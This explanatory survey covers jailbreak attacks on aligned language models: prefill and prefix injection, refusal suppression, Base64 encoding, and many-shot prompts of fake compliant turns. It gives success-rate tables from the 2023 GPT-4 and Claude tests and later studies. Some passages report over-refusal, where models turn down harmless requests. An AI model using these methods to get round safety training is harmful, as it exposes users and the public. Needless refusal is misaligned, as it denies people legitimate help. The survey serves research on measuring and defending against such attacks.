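# Attacks on aligned language models through in-context learning, text continuation and domain transfer

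## How aligned models are trained and what these attacks use

A large language model predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it can write answers, translations or software by picking one token after another. Companies that offer these models to the public usually train them further to help with ordinary requests and refuse certain others, such as requests for help with a crime. A model with this further training is called an aligned language model.

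A jailbreak is a changed prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would refuse if asked directly. People have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its first release, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt noted in *Jailbroken* (2023). Some jailbreaks use arguments or stories. Others use the model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples, continue a text in the way it began, or apply skills from English prose to other languages, ciphers and program code. These abilities can get past the refusals in large part because of how developers build the model.

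### Three stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Few companies publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Another 100 billion followed, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more to prepare the models for long documents. The result is a base model, which has wide knowledge and some command of many languages and notations, but only a weak tendency to follow instructions. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

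In instruction tuning, developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards the model treats a prompt as a task and carries it out.

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to decline certain tasks. Developers can use supervised training, in which restricted requests are paired with refusals. They can also use preference learning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes two methods of preference learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on people's preferences and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

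Developers often combine instruction and safety data in the same training runs. The Olmo 3 mixture, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reprints, has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of its safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

This training greatly reduces unsafe answers to direct requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% in the finished model, after DPO and reinforcement learning. On another test set, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8%. Nearly all the improvement came from supervised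 fine-tuning, and the later training reversed some of it.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found the same broad pattern in other model families. They also found a side effect, over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests. On one test of harmless prompts, the Olmo 3 base model refused 3.0% and the finished model refused 52.5%. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose only from 2.1% to 4.6%, so the size of the effect varies a good deal with the training method.

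Pretraining seems to determine much of which jailbreaks work on a model, even after safety fine-tuning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took base models from 75 pretraining runs and gave each the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They tested all 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from separate pretraining runs that used the same data but a different random initialization. Pretraining on different data lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. The models had a billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

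### One token at a time

All three stages leave the basic mechanism alone. The model writes by autoregressive generation: it produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Take the question "Can you come on Friday?" and two possible answers of four tokens each, "No, I cannot" and "Yes, I can" (the comma is a token). Suppose the model opens with "No" with probability 0.9 and with "Yes" with probability 0.1. After either word it writes a comma with probability 0.9 and then "I" with probability 0.8. After "No, I" it writes "cannot" with probability 0.95, and after "Yes, I" it writes "can" with probability 0.95. The full answers then have these probabilities:

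- "No, I cannot": 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62
- "Yes, I can": 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.07

If someone other than the model writes the "Yes", the first factor drops out, and the remaining three tokens of the acceptance have probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68, ten times the earlier figure. The formula depends on the text so far, not on who wrote it, so a model that nearly always declines will usually accept once its answer has a different first word, even though its weights haven't changed. Text that someone places at the start of the model's answer is called a prefill. Alignment is called shallow if safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and in that case prefills strongly affect refusals.

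### In-context learning and domain transfer

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers on attacks and defences, separates this mechanism from the capabilities that training builds on it. One of these capabilities is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:", a capable model adds "lait", though the prompt doesn't mention French. Each worked example is called a shot. Shots can also convey a style. If a prompt shows five customer questions with answers in rhyme, the sixth answer will probably rhyme too, but the rhyming stops if the examples are removed.

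Domain transfer is the use of a skill learned from one kind of text on another kind. A model that learned to summarise mainly from English examples can often summarise a paragraph in Zulu. Many models can also read Base64, which encodes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, because such strings are common on the web. Developers hope that refusal, which is also a skill, will transfer as widely, but they have much less refusal data than pretraining text to ensure that it does.

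### Arguing with a rule, or going round it

Many jailbreaks make a prohibited request openly and add a reason why the content rule should not apply in this case. The user may write that the request is for research or a novel, or that an employer has approved it. Whether the attack works depends on how the model responds to that reason.

An attack that relies on a capability needs no reason. It changes the surroundings of the request, or its form, so that the model's ordinary way of working leads to an answer. One restricted request could meet all three capabilities like this:

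- For in-context learning, the attacker puts a series of questions and answers before it, in which an assistant has already complied with other restricted requests.
- For continuation, the attacker writes the opening of the answer, so that the model takes over from a point where it seems to have agreed.
- For domain transfer, the attacker puts the request into a language or code that the model can read but seldom met in safety training.

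Wei and colleagues attribute such failures to competing objectives, where a prompt makes safety conflict with fluency or obedience, and to mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. Real prompts often combine an argument with the use of a capability. A role-play story, for example, gives the model both an excuse and a text to continue. The distinction still matters for fixing these failures, because a developer can teach a model to distrust an excuse without making it much less useful, but few customers want a model that cannot learn from examples, write coherent sentences or read languages other than English.

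### What different attackers can do

An attacker with only a chat window has the least control. Wei and colleagues assumed such an attacker, who cannot see the weights or training data and cannot alter the message history or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). This attacker can still paste in long passages of examples, write in any language and try again after each refusal. They can also ask the model to begin its answer with certain words, but cannot write the start of the answer themselves.

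An application programming interface (API), through which other software sends prompts to the model, may also let that software supply the model's side of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, explains that the software normally sends the whole conversation each time, and that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, the company's model. Developers use this to resume a saved conversation or to show the style they want. An attacker can use it to put compliant answers under the model's name. The guide also gives a harmless example of a prefill, in which the developer writes the start of the model's answer. After a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", the developer writes "The answer is (" and the model supplies the letter C. The example uses an older model. Claude 4.6 and later versions do not support prefills, according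 to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), change notes from the software company Agno.

API users also choose the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 5's susceptibility to prefills and to harmful system prompts separately, and found it slightly more susceptible to both than the previous version.

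Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can prefill any answer, change how the program picks tokens, use the weights to search for effective prompts, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The original developer also cannot filter the model's answers. A defence such as blocking prefills can therefore protect a hosted service but not a model running on somebody's own computer.

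### Measuring attack success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate: the share of test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{requests that drew a harmful answer}}{\text{requests tested}}$$

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pairs this number with the rate of unsafe answers to the same requests, unmodified, since a model may answer some of them without any attack. The formula does not specify who decides whether an answer is harmful. A person can decide, but most studies use a program called a judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that different judges use different definitions of success.

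Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice can matter. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters, with 50 requests per model, and scored the answers in three ways. One method counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Another used a classifier trained on human preferences. In the third, the language model Qwen3 checked whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. The rates for three of the attacks, and for the unchanged requests, averaged over the models, were:

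| Prompt | Answers per request | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into four languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Twenty harmful examples | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Unchanged request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranked first by the phrase test but last by the Qwen3 judge, where it did worse than no attack. Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The attack relies on a model's language ability, and these small models may have had too little of it. Persuasion, which uses arguments, did best by the Qwen3 judge, so attacks that rely on a model's capabilities are not always stronger than other kinds.

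Careful judges make errors too. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers but also flagged harmless ones, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a human audit found that judges did on average no better than chance on answers produced under attack. The errors need not cancel out when researchers compare two models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result for a true success rate α:

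$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. In their example, half of each of two models' answers are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rate can still be 60% for one model (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30) and 46% for the other (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16).

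The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p$ = 0.01 that is 1% with one try, about 60% with 90 and 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison on a Llama 2 model in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%, and found that the first had 392 answers per request to choose from while the second had one. Repeating a request can even succeed without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. With Qwen3 as the judge, half of the requests succeeded at least once, though none had succeeded with a single answer each. A rough count by hand gave 42% instead of half.

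Test sets also differ. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large earlier study and found that some asked for permitted content, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Only one of ten prompts about political activities clearly breached the policy it was meant to test. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set without any attack, which would look alarming if the prompts all asked for forbidden content.

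A single success rate can also hide how much depends on the exact version of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single setting of an attack succeeded on 18 to 33 percentage points fewer requests than all the tested settings did together. The best version may also differ between closely related models. When Chang and colleagues picked the best of 91 attack templates on one model, it was still the best after a new pretraining run in only 27% of comparisons.

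## The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested their two explanations for jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both companies had already trained their newest models against known attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The models are long out of date, so the attacks' success rates don't measure how well current systems resist the same methods.

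Wei and colleagues used the two explanations to account for existing attacks and to design new ones. If an explanation is right, researchers should be able to use it to write new prompts that work and to predict which changes will make those prompts fail.

### Competing objectives

When a user directly requests harmful content, following the instruction conflicts with refusing, and safety fine-tuning covers that case. An attacker can add demands that make refusing conflict with the rest of the model's training too.

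In one attack, which Wei and colleagues call prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. The model writes the phrase because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation, because people seldom agree to something and then decline it in the next sentence.

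Another design, refusal suppression, restricts the wording of the answer, for example by banning apologies and words common in refusals. These rules make the usual first tokens of a refusal less likely, and once the model has begun to answer, it tends to continue. Style rules can have a similar effect, because a model limited to short words can't easily produce its usual formal refusal. The role-play prompts popular at the time combined several of these devices, with long instructions for playing a character and a label to write before each of the character's answers.

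### Mismatched generalization

The main example of mismatched generalization is Base64. Large models learned to follow Base64 instructions during pretraining, but the safety data probably contained few or no restricted requests in Base64. A model can then carry out such a request as it would any other task.

Besides putting the request in code, Wei and colleagues hid it among unrelated tasks, asked for the answer in an unusual data format, or asked for an encyclopedia article on the subject. They thought safety training had probably neglected these forms too.

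### How the tests worked

The 30 methods include the unchanged request, some deliberately weakened attacks, four popular role-play prompts from a website and one attack through the system prompt. Wei and colleagues tried them on 32 curated requests. Half were the harmful examples in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and half came from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers. The companies had used such examples to guide safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them.

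For a larger test, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 write 500 harmful requests, then removed near-duplicates and any request that GPT-4 or Claude answered without an attack, which left 317. They did not look at these until they had collected the answers, so they could not have tuned the attacks to them. To reduce labelling, they ran only the three most successful methods on this set.

The researchers read the answers themselves and sorted them into refusals, harmful answers on the subject of the request, and unclear cases, where the model misunderstood or drifted to something harmless. Many answers were in code and contained errors, which would have made automatic judging difficult. The drawback is that the researchers were judging their own attacks, although they followed a written scheme.

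The tests also paired each method with one harmless question, about a mythical creature, to check that the model could still answer under the attack. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was 0, so the model always picked the most probable token.

These are the shares of the 32 curated requests that drew a harmful answer. One request is worth about three percentage points.

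| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Compliant opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Neutral greeting as opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Rules against refusing | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 for both | 34% | 38% | 3% |
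| Most successful role-play prompt on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Opening, rules and Base64 together | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same with style rules | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same with style rules and a web-page format | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Combined attacks

On GPT-4 and Claude, the combinations did far better than the single methods they contained. Part of the gain may come from having several chances in one prompt. If the compliant opening, the rules and Base64 had succeeded independently on GPT-4, trying them one after another would have worked on about 61% of requests, slightly more than the 56% for all three in one prompt. On Claude, the same calculation gives 48%, well below the actual 66%. The compliant opening never worked on Claude by itself, but it may have helped once the other two methods had made a refusal less likely.

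The 100% in the last row also needs careful interpretation, because 28 unrelated methods that each worked a tenth of the time would together succeed on about 95% of requests. On the 317 held-out requests, however, Wei and colleagues used only three methods, and at least one worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. One of the three was a role-play prompt that never worked on Claude, so Claude's 99% came entirely from the other two. The single best method worked on 93% of requests for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude.

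The results also held at temperature 1. With five answers per request, the three best methods each succeeded on GPT-4 between 74% and 84% of the time, and together they failed on only one of the 32 curated requests.

Combining techniques also worked better in a much smaller test on a newer model. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and three together succeeded in five. They regard this as mismatched generalization because they think safety training had covered the techniques individually but not together. But their prompts also gave the model a professional role and extra tasks, so the result fits competing objectives about as well.

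### Changing one part of an attack

The neutral greeting is a check on prefix injection. If any instruction about the opening could distract a model from refusing, a greeting should work as well as a phrase of agreement. On GPT-4, the greeting succeeded on two of 32 requests and the agreement on seven. The agreement did better, as predicted, but a difference of five requests could be partly chance. The gap was wider on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one success for the greeting and nine for the agreement. Neither opening worked on Claude, so the comparison is uninformative there.

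The inverted rules are stronger evidence that the failures depended on what the instructions demanded, not just on the length of the list. These rules encouraged apologies and disclaimers instead of banning them, in a prompt of much the same form. No request succeeded on any of the three models with the inverted rules. With the original rules, eight succeeded on GPT-4, five on Claude and nine on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

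Encoding only the request in Base64 succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4, against 34% when the answer was also in Base64, so unfamiliar input alone does not seem to be enough to prevent a refusal. One of the published refusals suggests a reason. GPT-4 first wrote out the request in plain English, which safety training covers, and then declined it. Demanding an encoded answer probably makes this step less likely. Wei and colleagues add that a partly written Base64 answer guides the tokens that follow, much as a compliant opening does. Their clearest example of mismatched generalization thus seems to depend partly on continuation too.

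### Claude and role play

Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. In their full results, three of the four popular role-play prompts never worked on Claude v1.3, and the fourth worked on three of the 32 requests (9%). The main text gives 0% for all four. On GPT-4, the four prompts succeeded on 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of requests.

With two of the prompts, Claude also failed to answer the harmless question about the mythical creature. It seems to have learned to reject a kind of prompt, regardless of the request. This stopped most of the role-play attacks, but it would frustrate a user who wanted a harmless story.

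The training gave little protection against other attacks. Two of the three combinations worked more often on Claude than on GPT-4, as did a method that splits up the sensitive words in a request (59% on Claude, 34% on GPT-4). Wei and colleagues conclude that training against particular attacks is insufficient. A developer could keep adding new attacks to the training data, but ten simple techniques can be combined in 1,013 ways. This approach could still work if training on some combinations protects well enough against others, but these tests did not measure that.

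### A weakness that needs ability

Base64 attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo only 3% of the time because the model mostly couldn't read Base64. Wei and colleagues marked 91% of its answers as unclear, and it also failed the harmless question in Base64. The three combination attacks all used Base64, and at least 97% of the answers to each were unclear. GPT-4 could read Base64, which made it vulnerable in a way the weaker model wasn't.

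One harmless question is a rough test of a model's ability to read Base64. Claude also got the encoded question wrong, yet it gave harmful answers to 38% of the encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's much larger number of unclear answers is better evidence that it had trouble with Base64.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was not safer than GPT-4 overall. The role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 succeeded on 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another went from 0% with GPT-4 to 66% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 was less vulnerable to some attacks but had new weaknesses. Model size may not be the only cause of these differences, since OpenAI had also given GPT-4 extensive safety training.

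### Would larger models fix the problem?

Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not fix either failure. For competing objectives, they point to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an earlier model whose methods GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, the training looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises:

$$E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,E[\log \pi(z)]$$

The first term is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, including any reward for refusing. The second penalizes moving away from $\pi_0$, the model before this stage. The third rewards the model for predicting pretraining text $z$. The constants β and γ set the weights, so safety always trades off against preserving the way the model wrote before.

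A small calculation shows how an attack can exploit the trade-off. Ignore the third term, and suppose that every refusal earns the same reward and every harmful answer a reward lower by $\Delta r$. The best possible model then has these odds of refusing:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

If training multiplies the odds of refusal by 1,000, a model that refused a direct request at odds of 1 to 10 would refuse it at 100 to 1 after training. If the earlier model's odds were only 1 to 100,000 after a compliant opening, the trained model would refuse at 1 to 100, so it would still nearly always comply.

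A larger model may come closer to the best solution of this formula, but the trade-off remains. The developer can shift it by rewarding refusals more or penalising change less, though this risks over-refusal or worse writing. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on size, but the conflict may still be manageable. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require developers to include human values from pretraining onward.

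"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that mismatched generalization occurs because larger models acquire more abilities and nothing guarantees that refusals will extend to all of them. Its evidence comes from Base64-encoded prompts, but a comparison of two commercial models can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, provide a cleaner test. They attacked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all aligned with the same method, using eight templates in the style of the 2023 tests. The attacker had up to ten tries per request, each using a random template. The success rate was 99% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 98% for three billion and 94% for seven billion. Larger size protected the model more against an attack that uses its weights to search for an effective string of tokens, where the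 success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

The templates' success depended much more on a model's stage of training than on its size. On Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, they succeeded on 100% of requests before alignment, 50% after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference training and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage rewarded answers with checkable results, so a model can become easier to attack while its developer improves something else.

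Other tests of small open-weight models also find no consistent benefit from size. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), the correlation between size and average attack success was a negligible 0.11. For two attacks written in meaningful language, it was 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to do worse, possibly because they understood the prompts better. *JailBound* (2026) found the highest success rates on mid-sized models in three families. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness among seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, though the models' ranking depended on how success was judged. These findings may not hold for the largest commercial models.

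Scale may still help a developer who trains against attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger models needed fewer attack examples to learn to resist them, though their training used more computing power. Attackers gained more than defenders from extra computing power at every size tested, but the trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage. The experiments used classification tasks such as spotting spam, which are much simpler than deciding what a chatbot should refuse. The results are compatible with the 2023 conclusion, which concerns scale without better safety training.

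### Safeguards that match the model

The other conclusion is that safeguards may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which Wei and colleagues call safety-capability parity. If a company uses a small, cheap model to screen requests and answers for a large one, and only the large model can read Base64, the small model can't detect harmful content in an encoded conversation. Human reviewers have the same difficulty with text they can't read.

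A capable model can also help an attacker disguise a request. In one method, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words for the attack to disguise. In another, the model had to invent its own disguise, and Claude sometimes chose Base64 without any suggestion from the researchers. A developer who lists dangerous encodings in advance may therefore miss some that the model can find itself.

Parity is a plausible inference, but Wei and colleagues did not test any filters. A filter for Base64 doesn't need a powerful model, since a few lines of ordinary software can decode the text before a small model checks it. A service could also block whatever its filter can't read, though this would inconvenience some legitimate users. The case for parity is stronger when a disguise is new, or when only a reader who understands a difficult subject would recognize the harm.

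*SoK* (2025), a later comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, also concludes that safety training must grow in proportion to model size. It attributes the GPT models' greater robustness to more extensive safety training, but the two companies' models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Evidence from inside open models

The commercial models were closed, so Wei and colleagues could test their explanations only by examining the models' answers. Open-weight models allow more direct tests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a "prominent hypothesis".

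Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for competing objectives among attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They switched off individual heads during a jailbreak that prompts the model to continue a text. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

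They then multiplied the output of selected heads by five in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta. On one test set the attack normally succeeded 16% of the time. Strengthening three safety heads cut this to 4.4%, and strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. These results are consistent with the two tendencies competing. But the answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the experiment shows more about how harmful answers begin than about whether the model completes them.

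*HARC* (2026) examines two internal signals, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. When the model read a role-play prompt, the harm signal remained but the refusal signal was weak. When it read an attack written as program code, both signals were weak. These results resemble the two failure modes, since in the first case the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, and in the second it barely recognises the harm. A third attack fits neither pattern because it weakened the harm signal but activated the refusal signal.

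In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models tested. But the attacks that lowered it most were not the ones that succeeded most often, so failure to recognise harm can't be the whole explanation for their success.

### How useful were the answers?

The 2023 labels record whether an answer was harmful and on the subject, but not whether it was correct. Wei and colleagues thought that the answers often looked informative and accurate, without measuring this. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, scored answers for quality as well:

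$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal sets the first factor to zero. The other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a willing but vague answer also scores poorly. Souly and colleagues tried 37 methods, including most of those from 2023, on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The scores were usually much lower than the success rates reported in the methods' original papers. Better refusals in the newer models may explain some of the difference.

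To isolate the effect on quality, they tested the same methods on a model without safety training and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Refusals hardly matter in either case. In both tests, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of accuracy directly. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics questions, used jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether the answers were right. One attack that rewrites the request reduced accuracy by as much as 92%, while some others hardly reduced it. Larger models did not generally lose less accuracy. They did not test the 2023 combinations, so their results do not show how many of GPT-4's harmful answers would have been useful to an attacker.

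## Many-shot prompts: harmful examples placed in the context

Most of the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 gave the model instructions, such as how to begin its answer or which words to avoid. A prompt can also give the model examples of an assistant complying with other restricted requests.

Zeming Wei and colleagues, in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), used this idea for both attack and defence. Their In-Context Attack puts a few examples of compliance before a restricted request. Their In-Context Defense puts a few examples of refusal before whatever the user sends, so that the model will continue the pattern. Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that this kind of attack could work even when the examples did not match the final request.

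A handful of harmful examples often has little effect. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, twenty did only modestly better than the unchanged request. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, also thought that using such examples unmodified might be inefficient. They changed the formatting and used an automatic search to choose the examples, and reached success rates above 80%, mostly above 95%, on two small Llama models. An attacker can avoid this search by using many more examples.

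### From a few examples to hundreds

The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. The largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as ten million within roughly a year, which made room for hundreds of examples. Anil and colleagues call an attack with that many examples "many-shot jailbreaking".

The researchers generated the examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the questions and answers, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the real request at the end, and sent it all to the target model as a single prompt. The standard version of the attack needs an API, because the chat sites of the time did not let users insert invented turns.

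The main target was Claude 2.0, and the main test used questions in four categories that AI companies' usage policies prohibit. A classifier, built by giving Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples, decided whether each answer was a refusal or potentially harmful. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
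|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues say in their summary that the attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five examples, and they describe its success with 256 as consistent. Their detailed figures for these four categories stop at 205 examples, or nearly 70,000 tokens, where violent and hateful requests still failed more often than they succeeded. "Consistent" is therefore generous, although success rates were still rising in every category.

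Some behaviour changed after far fewer examples. In another test, the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256.

To compare models from different companies, the researchers used yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic attitudes. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave the undesirable answer nearly every time after about 128 examples. A one-word answer is probably easier to change than a refusal to give detailed instructions, so the result shows that the effect occurred in all five models, but not that they would be equally likely to give dangerous instructions.

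Another part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0. The best other attack tested on that model in HarmBench without access to its weights had succeeded on 2%.

### Varied examples and larger models

An attacker who wants forbidden information may have no examples of it to put in the prompt, so Anil and colleagues tested requests about deception with examples on other subjects. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but examples from all the categories except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. In most other categories, the mismatch in subject weakened the attack, but success still increased with the number of examples.

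One explanation is that narrow examples teach the model to comply with one kind of request, while varied ones suggest an assistant that complies with everything. Examples from the same category as the request still improved the results in the HarmBench test, especially when there were few of them.

The layout of the dialogue mattered less. When Anil and colleagues swapped the labels for user and assistant, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the attack seemed to become slightly stronger, perhaps because safety training had not covered these layouts. They also replaced the labels with unrelated words and examined the model's internal representations. Over the first few exchanges, the representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the usual ones, so the model was learning from context who was speaking.

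Anil and colleagues then compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to need fewer examples because they learned faster from the context. The attack would then be a by-product of a useful ability, as GPT-4's weakness to Base64 is. The evidence on size is mixed, though. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size had no effect on the speed of learning fitted two ordinary question sets well, but not the psychopathy questions.

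### The power law

Success rates are uninformative while an attack almost never works. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers written in advance. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an answer, so a lower number means that the answer is more likely. It can reveal that an attack is getting stronger before the first success. For $n$ examples, the average followed a power law:

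$$\text{NLL}(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

$C$ sets the starting level, α determines how quickly the NLL falls as the prompt gets longer, and $K$ is the floor. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with $C$ setting its height and α its slope.

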